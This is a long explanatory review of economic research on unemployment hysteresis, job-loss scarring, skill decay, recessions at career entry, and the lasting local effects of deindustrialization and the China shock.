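Disinflations are a useful test because their cause is known and temporary. In his 2017 review of the natural rate hypothesis, Blanchard therefore looked beyond the 1980s and identified 122 recessions in 22 advanced economies over 50 years. Deliberate disinflation was the immediate cause of 22 of the recessions. For each of these 22, he took average unemployment over several years after the recession, for example from the third to the seventh year, and subtracted the average over several years before it. He left out the last two years before the recession in case they had been an unsustainable boom.

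On average, unemployment was 1 to 3 percentage points higher afterwards, depending on which years Blanchard compared. It was higher in 15 of the 22 cases using the years that gave the smallest average increase, and in 19 using the years that gave the largest. Inflation was changing little by then, which suggests the natural rate had risen along with actual unemployment.

This evidence is weaker than the number of cases suggests. Most of the 22 recessions happened in the early 1980s, so anything else that raised unemployment across the rich world at that time would look like an effect of disinflation. Blanchard found similar increases after 33 recessions that followed jumps in the oil price and 19 that followed financial crises. But the oil recessions all took place between the mid-1970s and the early 1980s, and 12 of the 19 financial ones took place in the late 2000s, so the 74 recessions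 come mostly from three periods.

The results for output were much less consistent. Blanchard extended each country's earlier growth trend and compared it with output after a disinflation. Output was below the trend in only 55 percent of the comparisons, not much more than chance would produce. Employment was consistently below its trend, but output per worker was often above its own, which partly offset the lower employment. Perhaps the recessions had closed the least productive firms. However, the productivity results changed a lot with the choice of years, and Blanchard concluded that the overall evidence for hysteresis is suggestive but not conclusive.

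### The United States after 2009

US unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 percent in the Great Recession of 2007–09 and was back at 5 percent in 2015. But the prime-age employment rate was still 2.6 percentage points lower than in 2007. The recession may have caused this drop, but it may also have come from slower changes, such as new technology or foreign competition, that would have put less-skilled people out of work even without a recession.

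In *Employment Hysteresis from the Great Recession*, Yagan (2017) separated the recession's effects from those of slower changes by comparing places. The slower changes affected the whole country, while the recession hit Phoenix much harder than San Antonio. Yagan drew a 2 percent random sample from federal tax records and followed American citizens who were between 30 and 49 in 2007. Yagan assigned each person to the area where they lived in January 2007, even if they later moved. Otherwise, retired or disabled people who moved to hard-hit places because housing had become cheap would have looked as if the recession had put them out of work.

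Anyone with any wages or contractor income in 2015 counted as employed. Among people of the same age who had worked in the same industry for similar pay in 2006, each extra percentage point of local unemployment between 2007 and 2009 lowered the chance of working at all in 2015 by 0.39 percentage points. The difference between the hardest-hit and least-hit fifths of areas was 1.7 points. Employment in the hard-hit areas had not been on a downward trend before the recession. The effect was nearly as large when Yagan compared people who had worked for the same retail chain in different places. It was closer to 0.30 in some other comparisons, and the abstract of the published version (2019) reports it as "over 0.3".

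Local unemployment rates did not show this damage, because most of the people missing from work in 2015 had stopped looking for it. The losses were largest among older and low-paid workers. Few people avoided the losses by moving, although migration had helped hard-hit regions catch up after earlier recessions.

National unemployment rose by a little under 5 points between 2007 and 2009. If each point reduced employment by 0.30 to 0.39 points, the national loss was roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, or 58 to 76 percent of the fall in employment in this age group that aging does not explain. Yagan calls this a naive extrapolation. The gap between San Antonio and Phoenix exaggerates the national loss if firms in San Antonio took customers from failing firms in Phoenix, but understates it if the slump in Phoenix also reduced spending in San Antonio.

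The location of a layoff seems to have mattered a great deal. Among people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in 2008 and 2009, those in hard-hit areas were still less likely to be working in 2015 than those elsewhere. The gap was about as large as in the full sample. Workers in hard-hit areas may have lost skills during longer spells without work, or local demand for labor may have stayed low, and Yagan considers both explanations plausible. Only the first is damage to the workers themselves, since low local demand would also hurt people who were still at school in 2008.

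Disability insurance probably explains little of the loss. Blanchard used the national relationship between unemployment and disability claims to estimate that the recession had permanently removed about 800,000 people from the labor force. In the tax records, though, people from hard-hit areas did not receive significantly more in disability benefits, and any extra benefits replaced only about 2 percent of their lost earnings in 2015.

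### How unemployment recovers

US unemployment has come back down after every recession since the Second World War, at a remarkably regular pace. In *The Inexorable Recoveries of Unemployment*, Hall and Kudlyak (2022) studied ten recoveries between 1949 and 2020 and found that unemployment falls by about a tenth of its level each year, for example from 7 percent to about 6.3 percent. Ten years at that pace would take unemployment from 10 percent to 3.5 percent, its actual level in February 2020, a little over ten years after its peak. The recovery after 2009 was considered slow because output grew slowly, but unemployment fell at about the usual pace. Measures that include people who want a job but have given up looking fell at much the same pace, and so did unemployment in many other countries.

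This is strong evidence against strict hysteresis in US unemployment. The decline is still puzzlingly slow, though, since normal job-finding and separation rates would remove nearly all the extra unemployment within a year. Hall and Kudlyak (2020), in *Why Has the US Economy Recovered So Consistently from Every Recession*, suggest that high unemployment itself discourages firms from creating jobs. That would explain why, during a recovery, unemployment is above normal even among people who did not lose a job in the recession. People who did lose a job often go through several short-lived ones before they find a stable one.

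Hall and Kudlyak measured how fast unemployment falls once it has started to fall. Their estimate doesn't show when the fall begins or, because a constant proportional decline has no floor, where it would end. If unemployment falls by a tenth each year, it takes between six and seven years to halve. If another recession arrives sooner, unemployment starts rising again from a higher level. A series of closely spaced shocks, like those of the 1970s and early 1980s, could therefore raise unemployment step by step even if every recovery proceeded at the usual speed.

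The recovery after 2020 was far faster. Unemployment fell from 14.7 percent in April 2020 to 3.9 percent in December 2021. Hall and Kudlyak attribute this to an unprecedented number of temporary layoffs. Many of the people laid off still had jobs to return to, and their employers called them back. They had little time to get out of practice and did not have to compete for a new job. The episode shows that even very high unemployment need not last, but it is a poor guide to layoffs in which the job disappears.

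The employment rate has recovered too. In November 2026, *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026) put unemployment at 4.03 percent and the prime-age employment rate at 80.7 percent. The prime-age rate had averaged just under 80 percent in 2007, so whatever held it down in 2015 did not do so permanently.

This does not mean that the people Yagan followed all went back to work. They were between 30 and 49 in 2007, so by 2026 they were between 49 and 68, and most of them were too old to count in the prime-age rate. Some probably did return, since the rate had already regained its 2007 level by 2019, when more of them were still under 55. But much of the recovery came from younger people who started their careers after the recession. That is the pattern to expect if the recession damaged particular workers and did not permanently reduce the number of jobs. (More women work now than in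 2007, which could hide a remaining loss among men.)

### Booms and the word "permanent"

Studies of particular recessions have trouble ruling out the effects of other events at the time. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a statistical model of the whole US economy. A fall in demand lowers both output and inflation, while a fall in supply lowers output but raises inflation, so the direction of inflation in the first few months usually shows which kind of shock has occurred. Earlier models of this type assumed that demand shocks have no permanent effect on output. Furlanetto and colleagues estimated the effect instead of assuming it was zero.

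"Estimating Hysteresis Effects" found that demand shocks with lasting effects on output were important, especially in data from the 1980s onward. Recessions caused by these shocks permanently lowered employment and investment but hardly changed output per worker. Employment stayed lower because more people became long-term unemployed or left the labor force, and those affected were mostly the least productive workers. Yagan had found much the same in different data.

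Luca Benati and Thomas Lubik, by contrast, found only a limited role for hysteresis. They made similar assumptions but used somewhat different variables and another period, as Di Francesco and Carnevale (2025) point out in *Are Hysteresis Effects Nonlinear?* With so few recessions to study, nobody can reliably distinguish a permanent effect from one that lasts fifteen years.

Di Francesco and Carnevale wanted to know whether booms have lasting effects as well. They applied the method of Furlanetto and colleagues to US data from 1983 to 2019 and then estimated, for every horizon up to ten years, an equation of this form:

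*y*(*t* + *h*) − *y*(*t* − 1) = *a* + *b* × *shock*(*t*) + *c* × |*shock*(*t*)|

Here *y* could be the participation rate, *h* is the number of quarters since the shock, and a positive shock is a fall in demand. (The full equation also controls for recent changes in *y*.) The last term depends on the size of the shock but not its sign. If *c* is zero, a boom and a slump of the same size have equal and opposite effects.

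For the first two or three years, slumps had a larger effect than booms, whose gains built up more slowly. After about four years, booms and slumps had about equally large effects on unemployment, long-term unemployment and participation, and both effects persisted. Unemployment among Black and Hispanic workers responded about twice as strongly as unemployment among white workers. Firms cut research spending after slumps, however, and did not raise it by a similar amount after booms. These results are less certain because the period contains only three recessions.

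Another paper called *Hysteresis in Unemployment* (Ball and Onken, 2022) found some support for lasting effects in OECD estimates of the natural rate for 29 countries. When unemployment was one point above the natural rate for a year, both rates ended up 0.16 points higher in the long run. At that rate, a slump that kept unemployment three points too high for two years would raise the natural rate by about one point. To their surprise, Ball and Onken found that falls in unemployment had larger lasting effects than rises. Blanchard had expected slumps to matter more, because the long-term unemployed make up a larger share of the unemployed as unemployment rises. Official estimates of the natural rate may partly follow recent unemployment, which would automatically produce some of the lasting effect that Ball and Onken measured.

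If booms can lower the natural rate of unemployment, it is misleading to call the effect of slumps permanent. Even under strict hysteresis, an opposite shock can cancel the effect of the first. Ball estimates that Spain's natural rate rose from 6.5 percent in 1980 to 14.4 percent in 1995, an increase that an economist could easily have called permanent at the time, but was back down to 7.5 percent in 2007.

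Ball counted nine falls in the natural rate of unemployment of at least three percentage points between 1980 and 2007. Five of them came with a surge in inflation at some point, a sign of strong demand. In Britain and Ireland, inflation later came back down without the natural rate rising again. The other four falls, in Spain, Italy, Finland and New Zealand, came without any large change in inflation, and each partly reversed an earlier rise. Ball suggests that hysteresis may be "long-lived but not permanent", so that unemployment eventually comes down even without a boom.

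When the unemployment rate comes back down, people do not regain what they lost while it was high. A Spaniard who lost a job at 50 in 1985 was 72 by the time Spain's natural rate of unemployment had fallen most of the way back.

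## What does losing a job, or starting work in a slump, do to a career?

When a plant closes, most of its workers eventually find other jobs, but many earn less for decades. Economists call this lasting harm scarring. They usually study it among displaced workers, people who lost a steady job because the employer cut the position or closed. People who quit or were fired for poor work might have earned less anyway. A mass layoff hits good and bad workers more or less alike, so it gives better evidence of what losing a job does.

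### Decades of lower pay

*Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed a 5 percent sample of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986, using earnings that employers reported to the state. It focused on workers who had been with one employer for at least six years by 1980 and then left as that employer shrank by 30 percent or more.

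Workers who left at the end of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in the late 1970s, $2,804 less than workers who kept their jobs throughout. By 1986 the gap was $8,008. Jacobson and colleagues count the increase of about $5,200, or 24 percent of the displaced workers' old pay, as the cost of displacement. The displaced workers' own pay had fallen by only $2,108. The rest of the loss was raises they missed, which a simple before-and-after comparison would leave out. Across everyone displaced between 1980 and 1986, the loss five years later was about 25 percent. Even people who found a new job in the same industry had large losses.

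Western Pennsylvania had double-digit unemployment in those years, so the losses might have been unusually large. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to see how much the state of the economy matters. They studied men aged 50 or under who lost a job in a mass layoff after at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. In the first year, men displaced in a recession earned 39 percent less than they otherwise would have, and men displaced in an expansion earned 25 percent less. Ten to twenty years later, the losses were still 15 to 20 percent for the recession group and about 10 percent for the expansion group.

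Davis and von Wachter then added up the losses over 20 years, discounting future losses by 5 percent a year. The average came to 1.7 years of former pay, but it depended heavily on unemployment at the time of the layoff:

| US unemployment rate in the year of the layoff | Loss over 20 years, in years of former pay | Loss as a share of expected earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | 9.9% |
| 5.0–5.9% | 1.56 | 10.9% |
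| 6.0–6.9% | 1.58 | 10.7% |
| 7.0–7.9% | 2.07 | 14.4% |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | 19.8% |

The losses after the tenth year are extrapolations, and the unemployment rate explains only about a quarter of the variation between years. A more basic objection is that firms choose whom to lay off, and they may choose people whose pay would have stagnated anyway. Von Wachter and two other colleagues had earlier checked this by comparing all the workers at firms with mass layoffs, including those who stayed, with all the workers at other firms. This comparison does not depend on whom the firm picked, and it produced very similar losses.

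### Why pay stays lower

Most American earnings records do not include hours, so they cannot show whether displaced workers earn less per hour or work fewer hours. Washington State's records include them. In *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020) used these records to compare 2,690 people who lost long-held jobs between 2008 and 2010 with about 13,000 who kept theirs. In the first quarter after displacement, earnings were down by almost half, mostly because people were working fewer hours. Five years later the loss was about 16 percent, of which 70 percent came from lower hourly pay and 30 percent from shorter hours.

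More than half of the fall in displaced workers' hourly pay came from the loss of a good match, meaning that the worker had been worth more to that particular employer than to most others. Another 17 percent came from lost employer premiums, the extra that some firms pay everyone compared with what other firms would pay the same people. Of the displaced workers, 70 percent moved to employers whose premium was at least as high as the old one. Lachowska and colleagues attribute the remaining 26 percent of the fall to job loss itself, including lost seniority and any stigma attached to having been laid off.

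Hourly pay dropped as soon as people lost their jobs and then recovered slowly. That looks more like skill obsolescence than like skills fading during months out of work.

### Health

Job loss also harms people's health. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies from many countries and concludes that unemployment worsens mental health and life satisfaction more than the lost income would explain, and that the harm grows the longer unemployment lasts. Part of the harm seems to come from the social expectation that adults work, since unemployed people who reach retirement age can become more satisfied with their lives even though their income and daily routine haven't changed.

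Some people who lose their jobs die earlier. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the work histories of Pennsylvania men to national death records up to 2006. Davis and von Wachter report that death rates rose by as much as 100 percent soon after displacement and were still higher 20 years later. If the increase is permanent, it shortens life by 1 to 1.5 years. Pennsylvania in the early 1980s was a very bad case, so the effect should usually be smaller. But researchers have also found higher mortality in the years after job loss in Sweden and Norway, where everyone has public health insurance.

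### Worse jobs or no jobs

Large, lasting pay losses do not by themselves raise the unemployment rate. A machinist who used to earn $30 an hour and now drives a van for $20 is much worse off, but the official survey counts both jobs as employment. Displacement can raise the long-run unemployment rate only if it raises the separation rate or lowers the job-finding rate for a long time.

In Washington, losing a job seems to have only slightly reduced people's chances of having work later. Five years after losing their jobs, displaced workers were 2.5 percentage points less likely to have any work in a given quarter, compared with a base of almost 100 percent. However, Lachowska and colleagues' main sample included only people with some earnings in the state in every calendar year, so it left out anyone who stopped working for good.

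Jacobson and colleagues had similarly excluded workers who never reappeared in Pennsylvania's earnings records after leaving their firms. These were about a quarter of the long-serving workers who left. Some had moved to another state or become self-employed, and others presumably never found another job, but the records don't show which. Including them with zero earnings would have raised the estimated loss by about 15 percentage points.

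These missing people could make a large difference to estimates of lost employment. According to Davis and von Wachter, 16 percent of the men who held steady jobs at larger firms in 1979 lost a job in a mass layoff over the next six years. If these men had each been 2.5 percentage points less likely to work afterwards, employment in the whole group would have been roughly 0.4 points lower. If a quarter of them had never worked again, it would have been roughly 4 points lower. The studies that measure pay losses most precisely are therefore little help in estimating how many people stop working. Yagan's comparison of local areas, which counted people with no earnings, is better evidence that a slump can keep people out of work for years.

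Pay losses can still lead to unemployment indirectly. Ljungqvist and Sargent argued that people may turn down job offers if their benefits are based on their former pay. Displaced workers also have less stable jobs for up to ten years, which raises the separation rate.

### Do skills decay during unemployment?

Skill decay could keep unemployment high by making firms less willing to advertise jobs, as in Pissarides's theory. The usual evidence for skill decay is that people who have been unemployed for longer take longer to find work and earn less when they do. But this may be because less productive workers take longer to find a job in the first place. A better test is to measure the same person's skills twice.

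*Time out of Work and Skill Depreciation* (Edin and Gustavsson, 2008) compared the scores of Swedes who took an international literacy test in 1994 and again in 1998. The test measures how well people can read and use practical printed information. A full year out of work was associated with a drop of 5 percentiles, for example from the 50th to the 45th.

Cohen, Johnston and Lindner (2025), in *Skill Depreciation during Unemployment*, found no such decline. They used a German survey that tested people within two months of becoming unemployed and again over the next three years. The tasks included solving arithmetic problems, recalling ten words and naming as many animals as possible in a minute. People who were still unemployed did about as well as before, and if anything slightly better. After a year, the researchers could rule out any loss of these skills large enough to lower pay by more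 than 1 percent. Yet people who had been unemployed for at least six months returned to work at wages 10 to 30 percent lower.

Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern among Americans aged 50 and over. Scores in that survey did fall after people retired, so the tests could detect a decline. Symptoms of depression and loneliness increased in both countries.

The German study is more convincing than the Swedish one on general abilities, because it tested people soon after they lost their jobs and then several times during the same spell of unemployment. The Swedish study tested only several hundred workers, four years apart. But the skills measured in the German study explain only 5 to 8 percent of the differences in people's previous wages. Someone can be as good at arithmetic as ever and still be out of practice with accounting software or a surgical procedure.

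Dinerstein, Megalokonomou and Yannelis, in *Human Capital Depreciation and Returns to Experience*, came closer to measuring performance on the job. Greece assigns teachers to posts in a way that makes some wait longer than others more or less by chance. Students' test scores were 0.05 standard deviations lower for each additional year their teacher had spent without formal employment. Dinerstein and colleagues estimate that unused teaching skills decay by 4.3 percent a year.

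These teachers were starting their careers, and their age may be part of the explanation. Cohen and colleagues cite separate research finding that people who faced high unemployment early in their careers had lower cognitive skills decades later. Skills tend to grow until about age 30, so unemployment may prevent young people from learning things that older workers already know. Most adults do not seem to lose general skills fast enough to become unemployable. It is less clear whether this is also true of occupational skills. A decay of about 4 percent a year could still matter in Pissarides's model if many applicants had been out of work for several years.

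### Do employers reject the long-term unemployed?

Kroft, Lange and Notowidigdo (2013), in *Duration Dependence and Labor Market Conditions*, tested whether employers screen out people with long gaps in their work history. They sent about 12,000 fictitious résumés to 3,000 employers advertising sales, customer service and office jobs in the 100 largest US metropolitan areas, and chose at random how long each applicant had been out of work, from one month to three years. About 7 percent of applicants who had been unemployed for one month got a callback, compared with 4 percent at eight months. Time out of work beyond eight months made almost no difference.

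The penalty was larger in cities with low unemployment, as the screening theory predicts, and skill decay would not readily explain this. Screening should therefore contribute less to hysteresis during a deep slump than after it, when employers again start to wonder why someone is still out of work.

*Factors Determining Callbacks to Job Applications by the Unemployed* (Farber, Silverman and von Wachter) reports a similar experiment that found no relationship between callbacks and time out of work. Its fictitious applicants were experienced, college-educated women seeking administrative support jobs. Employers who can see a long, solid career may learn little more from a recent gap, which could explain the different result, although neither experiment tested this directly. Being 50 or older, or having taken an interim job, did reduce callbacks.

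Callbacks can fall without reducing hiring if employers mainly ignore applicants whom they would have rejected after an interview. In *Statistical Discrimination and Duration Dependence in the Job Finding Rate*, Jarosch and Pilossoph (2019) built a model of this behavior in which even the large decline in callbacks had only modest effects on long-term unemployment.

### Who is still unemployed after six months?

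Some of the long-term unemployed were less likely to find work from the beginning. Suppose 100 people lose their jobs. Half of them have a 50 percent chance of finding work each month, and the other half have a 10 percent chance. In the first month, the average chance is 30 percent. After six months about 27 people are still looking, nearly all of them from the second group, and the average chance has fallen to 11 percent. The average fell because the people who find work easily left the pool of job seekers, even though each person's own chance stayed the same.

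Mueller and Spinnewijn (2025) measured how much this selection matters in *The Nature of Long-Term Unemployment*, using unusually detailed Swedish records of each person's work history, income and benefits. In 2006, newly unemployed people had a 70 percent chance of finding a job within six months. Those still unemployed after six months had a 55 percent chance of finding one in the next six. Differences between people that Mueller and Spinnewijn could predict from the records explained 49 percent of that decline. Including differences that showed up only when the same people became unemployed more than once raised the share to as much as 84 percent. Being out of work for six months would then have lowered a typical person's chance by between 2 and 8 percentage points.

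Evidence from Switzerland suggests that unemployment itself matters more. *Duration Dependence in Finding a Job*, which uses job seekers' records of more than 600,000 applications, attributes 45 percent of the decline to selection and 55 percent to real changes in people's chances. The longer people were unemployed, the fewer applications they sent and the fewer interviews they got. But their interviews became more likely to lead to offers, which suggests that employers were not finding them incompetent. Discouragement could partly explain the fall in applications, given the rise in depression that Cohen and colleagues observed.

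Selection weakens the case for hysteresis because part of the gap between short-term and long-term unemployed people would exist without any slump. But it does not explain why long-term unemployment rises in recessions. Mueller and Spinnewijn found that recessions lower almost everyone's chance of finding a job, and that changes in who is unemployed explain little of the fall.

### Starting work in a slump

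Leaving school or college in a recession can also harm a career. In *The Long-Term Labor Market Consequences of Graduating from College in a Bad Economy* (2010), Lisa Kahn followed white American men who graduated between 1979 and 1989. For each additional percentage point of national unemployment at graduation, they earned 6 to 7 percent less at first and about 2.5 percent less 15 years later. Those who graduated in worse years worked about as much as those who graduated in better ones, but in lower-level occupations.

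Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012), in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, found smaller losses in a much larger set of Canadian records. A recession that raised unemployment by five points lowered graduates' initial earnings by about 9 percent, or just under 2 percent per point. Half of the loss was gone after five years and nearly all after ten. The graduates had started at lower-paying firms and gradually moved to better ones, whereas in Washington the type of employer mattered little. New graduates have not yet built up a valuable match with any employer, so they have less to regain. Those with less advantageous degrees moved up more slowly, and some never caught up.

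*Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* offers one explanation for why slumps hurt the careers of both graduates and displaced workers. In its model, employers in skilled occupations raise their hiring standards during a slump, so people who would have qualified in a normal year have to start, or start again, in less skilled work.

Most young people don't have a degree, and those without one seem to fare worse in a slump than graduates do. *Unlucky Cohorts* (Schwandt and von Wachter, 2019) studied Americans of all education levels who entered the labor market between 1976 and 2015. Entering during a slump persistently lowered earnings, with the largest losses among nonwhite entrants and those who had not finished high school. Government support made up for only part of the loss.

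Researchers disagree about whether entrants also work less in the long run. Jesse Rothstein (2020), in *The Lost Generation?*, found that the effect on American graduates' wages faded by their early thirties, but that those who had started in a weak labor market remained less likely to have a job. This is nearly the opposite of Kahn's result. If Rothstein is right, a slump can lower employment until the people who started work in it reach retirement age, even if they never lost a job.

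Rothstein also found a decline that scarring could not explain. Employment rates among young graduates had been falling from one group of entrants to the next since about 2005, and people who entered after the economy had recovered did no better. Because these later entrants had no slump to recover from, a structural shift in the demand for young graduates, or in their willingness to work, is a more likely explanation than hysteresis. The cause did not reduce employment for everyone, since the overall prime-age employment rate had regained its 2007 level by 2019. The decline also began long before employers had generative AI.

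## What did deindustrialization and the China shock leave behind?

Unemployment in Massachusetts averaged 3.2 percent in 1987, three points below the national rate. By 1991 it was 9 percent, more than two points above. In *Regional Evolutions*, Blanchard and Katz (1992) studied how American states had recovered from such slumps since the Second World War. They found that unemployment returned to normal mainly because workers left the state.

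Deindustrialization, the long decline of factory and mining jobs, is a hard test of that finding because the jobs were concentrated in particular places and most never came back.

### Recovery by moving away

Blanchard and Katz compared each state with the national average to remove the effect of national recessions, and assumed that unexpected changes in a state's employment came from employers' demand for labor. When a state lost 100 jobs, about 30 more of its people were unemployed in the first year and 5 more were outside the labor force. The other 65 were people who had left the state or who would otherwise have moved there.

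An initial loss of 1 percent of a state's jobs grew to 2 percent after four years and settled at about 1.3 percent. Wages fell, which attracted some employers, but too few to replace the lost jobs. Even so, unemployment and participation returned to normal after five to seven years. Detroit, an extreme case of a place that shrank, had more than 1.8 million residents in 1950 and 640,000 in 2020 (Foschi et al., 2025).

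On this evidence, a local slump makes a place smaller but does not permanently raise its unemployment. However, moving lets people escape a slump only if employers elsewhere are hiring.

The pattern changed after the Great Recession. Yagan used Blanchard and Katz's method to divide the states into a harder-hit and a less-hit half. By 2015 the unemployment gap between the two had closed, but the employment rate in the harder-hit states, relative to the others, was still 1.74 percentage points lower than before the recession. After the recession of the early 1990s, the employment gap had closed within four years. Population adjusted about as much as it had in Blanchard and Katz's data, so lower migration does not explain the difference.

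### Measuring exposure to Chinese imports

The best evidence on lasting local damage comes from the China shock. China opened up to foreign trade and investment in the 1990s and joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In 1991 it supplied 3.1 percent of the manufactured goods that countries exported, and by 2015 it supplied 17.6 percent.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, compared 722 US commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people both live and work. Some zones made things that China had begun to export in bulk, such as furniture, toys and clothing, and others did not. Their measure of a zone's exposure divides the growth in imports among zones according to who made the competing goods:

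exposure of zone *i* = Σ (*Lᵢⱼ* / *Lⱼ*) × (Δ*Mⱼ* / *Lᵢ*)

*Lᵢⱼ* is the number of people in zone *i* who work in industry *j*, *Lⱼ* is that industry's national workforce, *Lᵢ* is the zone's total employment, and Δ*Mⱼ* is the growth in US imports from China of that industry's products. The sum runs over all industries.

Suppose 10,000 of a zone's 100,000 workers make furniture, and there are 500,000 furniture workers nationwide. If furniture imports from China grow by $10 billion, the formula assigns 2 percent of the increase to the zone, which is $200 million, or $2,000 for each of the zone's workers. A zone with as many factory workers, all making something China hardly exports, would get a figure near zero. Most of the variation in exposure comes from what factories make, and less than a quarter comes from how many factory workers a zone has.

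Imports can also grow for reasons unrelated to China. If Americans start buying more phones, phone imports rise, but American phone makers may hire more people too, so a simple comparison would understate the harm from imports. Autor and colleagues therefore used only the part of US import growth that they could predict from Chinese exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries, including Japan, Germany and Australia. If sales of Chinese furniture surge in all these countries at once, the cause is probably in China. Economists call the exports to the other countries an instrument.

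Without the instrument, the estimated effect on manufacturing employment is less than a third as large, though part of that gap comes from errors in measuring local employment. The instrument could still mislead if rich countries had something else in common, such as a housing boom that raised demand for steel and glass, or new technology that weakened the same industries in each country. Leaving out steel, glass and cement barely changed the results, and the zones later hit by Chinese imports had not been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s. These checks make other explanations less likely, but they cannot exclude a technology that arrived at the same time as the imports.

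### Jobs, participation and benefits

The table shows what Autor and colleagues found for each additional $1,000 of imports per worker over ten years. Nationally, average imports per worker rose by about $1,100 in the 1990s and another $1,800 between 2000 and 2007. Changes are in percentage points of the population aged 16 to 64, and "college" includes anyone with at least a year of higher education.

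| | Everyone | College | No college |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in manufacturing | −0.60 | −0.59 | −0.58 |
| Working in other sectors | −0.18 | +0.17 | −0.53 |
| Unemployed | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.28 |
| Outside the labor force | +0.55 | +0.30 | +0.83 |

Workers with some college education lost factory jobs at about the same rate as workers with none. But workers with no college education also lost jobs in other sectors, perhaps because laid-off factory workers and their employers were spending less on local construction, transport and shops. The overall employment rate fell by 1.11 percentage points for people with no college education, compared with 0.42 for people with some.

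For every person the China shock added to the unemployed, it added two or three to those outside the labor force, so local unemployment rates did not capture most of the damage.

About a tenth of the fall in employment corresponded to new recipients of federal disability insurance, and most people who join that program stay on it until they retire or die. Total government transfers rose by $58 a year per resident, but only 23 cents of that came from the federal program for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Household wage income fell by about $549 a year per working-age adult, so benefits replaced only a small part of the loss.

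### After the surge ended

The first study's data ended in 2007, when Chinese imports were still growing quickly. Imports leveled off around 2010, and *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) covers the next nine years. If people only needed time to find other work or move away, the harder-hit zones should have started to catch up.

On average, the overall employment rate in these zones was still lower in 2019 than it would otherwise have been. Autor and colleagues used two sets of data, and at the midpoint of their estimates, the decline in the overall employment rate was 86 percent as large as the decline in the manufacturing employment rate. Income per person was lower too. The estimates for overall employment are much less precise than those for manufacturing, but both sets of data show a decline.

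This does not quite fit the definition of hysteresis, because Chinese imports leveled off but did not fall back. Lower factory employment is expected for as long as the imports continue, so that part of the loss is a structural shift. It is harder to explain why other employers had still not hired the people left without work nearly a decade after the fastest growth in imports ended.

The averages also hide a large difference between zones. Hickory and Raleigh, both in North Carolina, were among the 5 percent of zones most exposed in the country. In 2000, 43 percent of working-age adults in Hickory had a manufacturing job and fewer than 16 percent had a bachelor's degree. In Raleigh, 17 percent worked in manufacturing and 34 percent had a degree.

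Autor and colleagues divided all zones by their share of college-educated residents and found that those with a below-average share accounted for the lasting fall in employment. In these zones, each additional percentage point of the market that local industries lost to Chinese imports reduced manufacturing employment by 1.7 percent of the working-age population and total employment by 2.5 percent, while the number of working-age residents hardly changed. Zones with more college-educated residents recovered by losing population, much as Blanchard and Katz had described. Their working-age population fell by about 9 percent for each point, and their employment rate ended up higher than before.

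### New jobs for different people

A town's employment can recover even if the people who lost their jobs do not. In *Places versus people* (2025), Autor, Dorn and colleagues linked job records to census data and followed individual workers from 2000 to 2019. The next table compares a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation above average with an average zone. The first three rows are in percent of the zone's working-age population in 2000, and the last is in percentage points.

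| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate | −1.4 | about −1 |

After 2010 the exposed zones more than made up for their lost factory jobs, but a smaller share of their residents had work than before, compared with other zones. This was possible because their populations had grown. If a town with 1,000 working-age adults and 700 jobs gains 21 jobs and 50 adults, its employment rate falls from 70 percent to 68.7 percent.

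More than half of the new jobs were in health care and education, and most of the others were in shops, restaurants and hotels. These industries generally pay less than manufacturing does for similar workers. Women, college graduates, immigrants and ethnic minorities got a disproportionate share of the jobs, and many of these workers were taking their first job. Former factory workers were more likely than similar people elsewhere to stop working or move into lower-paid work, and less likely to take a job in another zone. The working-paper version, *Places versus People* (2025), describes them as aging in place. Most did not leave the labor force, but as a group they never fully regained their old earnings.

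This looks more like lasting damage to particular workers than a permanent shortage of jobs, since employers hired newcomers and young people reaching working age. Age may also explain some of the lower employment rate. The population grew fastest among people aged 40 to 64, and those nearing retirement are less likely to work regardless of imports.

The two later studies differ on population. Autor and colleagues found in 2021 that exposed zones lost some residents on balance, especially immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39. Their 2025 study found that the zones' working-age population grew 5 percent more than elsewhere, or 3 percent more after allowing for earlier population trends. The studies use different data and controls, and it isn't obvious which is right. If the 2021 result is closer to the truth, the recovery in the number of jobs may be weaker than the table suggests. Both find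 that the employment rate in exposed zones was still lower in 2019.

### Coal and hidden unemployment

Coal mining declined earlier and shows a similar pattern. US coal employment nearly doubled in the 1970s, when energy was expensive, to about 264,000 in 1979, then fell to 80,000 by 2000. Autor and colleagues found that employment rates in coal areas kept falling relative to other places until about 2003 and were still lower in 2006, a quarter of a century after the decline began. By 2019 the estimated employment gap was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, although pay per worker was clearly still lower.

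People moved away from the coal areas, but the effect on population was small and did not become clear until well after 2000. By 2006, the employment rate in an area that coal's decline had hit harder than 95 percent of the country had fallen only about 0.3 percentage points relative to a typical area. Since most areas have no coal, the decline could hardly have affected the national employment rate.

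In Britain, most coal mines closed in the decade after the miners' strike of 1984–85. Christina Beatty and Stephen Fothergill studied the coalfields in the 1990s and found that many of the men who lost work never appeared in the unemployment figures. They instead claimed sickness and disability benefits, which usually paid more than unemployment benefits and did not require them to look for a job.

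Mining is hard on the body, and many of the men had real health problems, so these claims were not necessarily fraudulent. But some had worked with those problems until the mines closed, and would probably have kept working if there had been jobs. Beatty and Fothergill called this hidden unemployment. The official categories record a person as either ill or unemployed, even when both are true.

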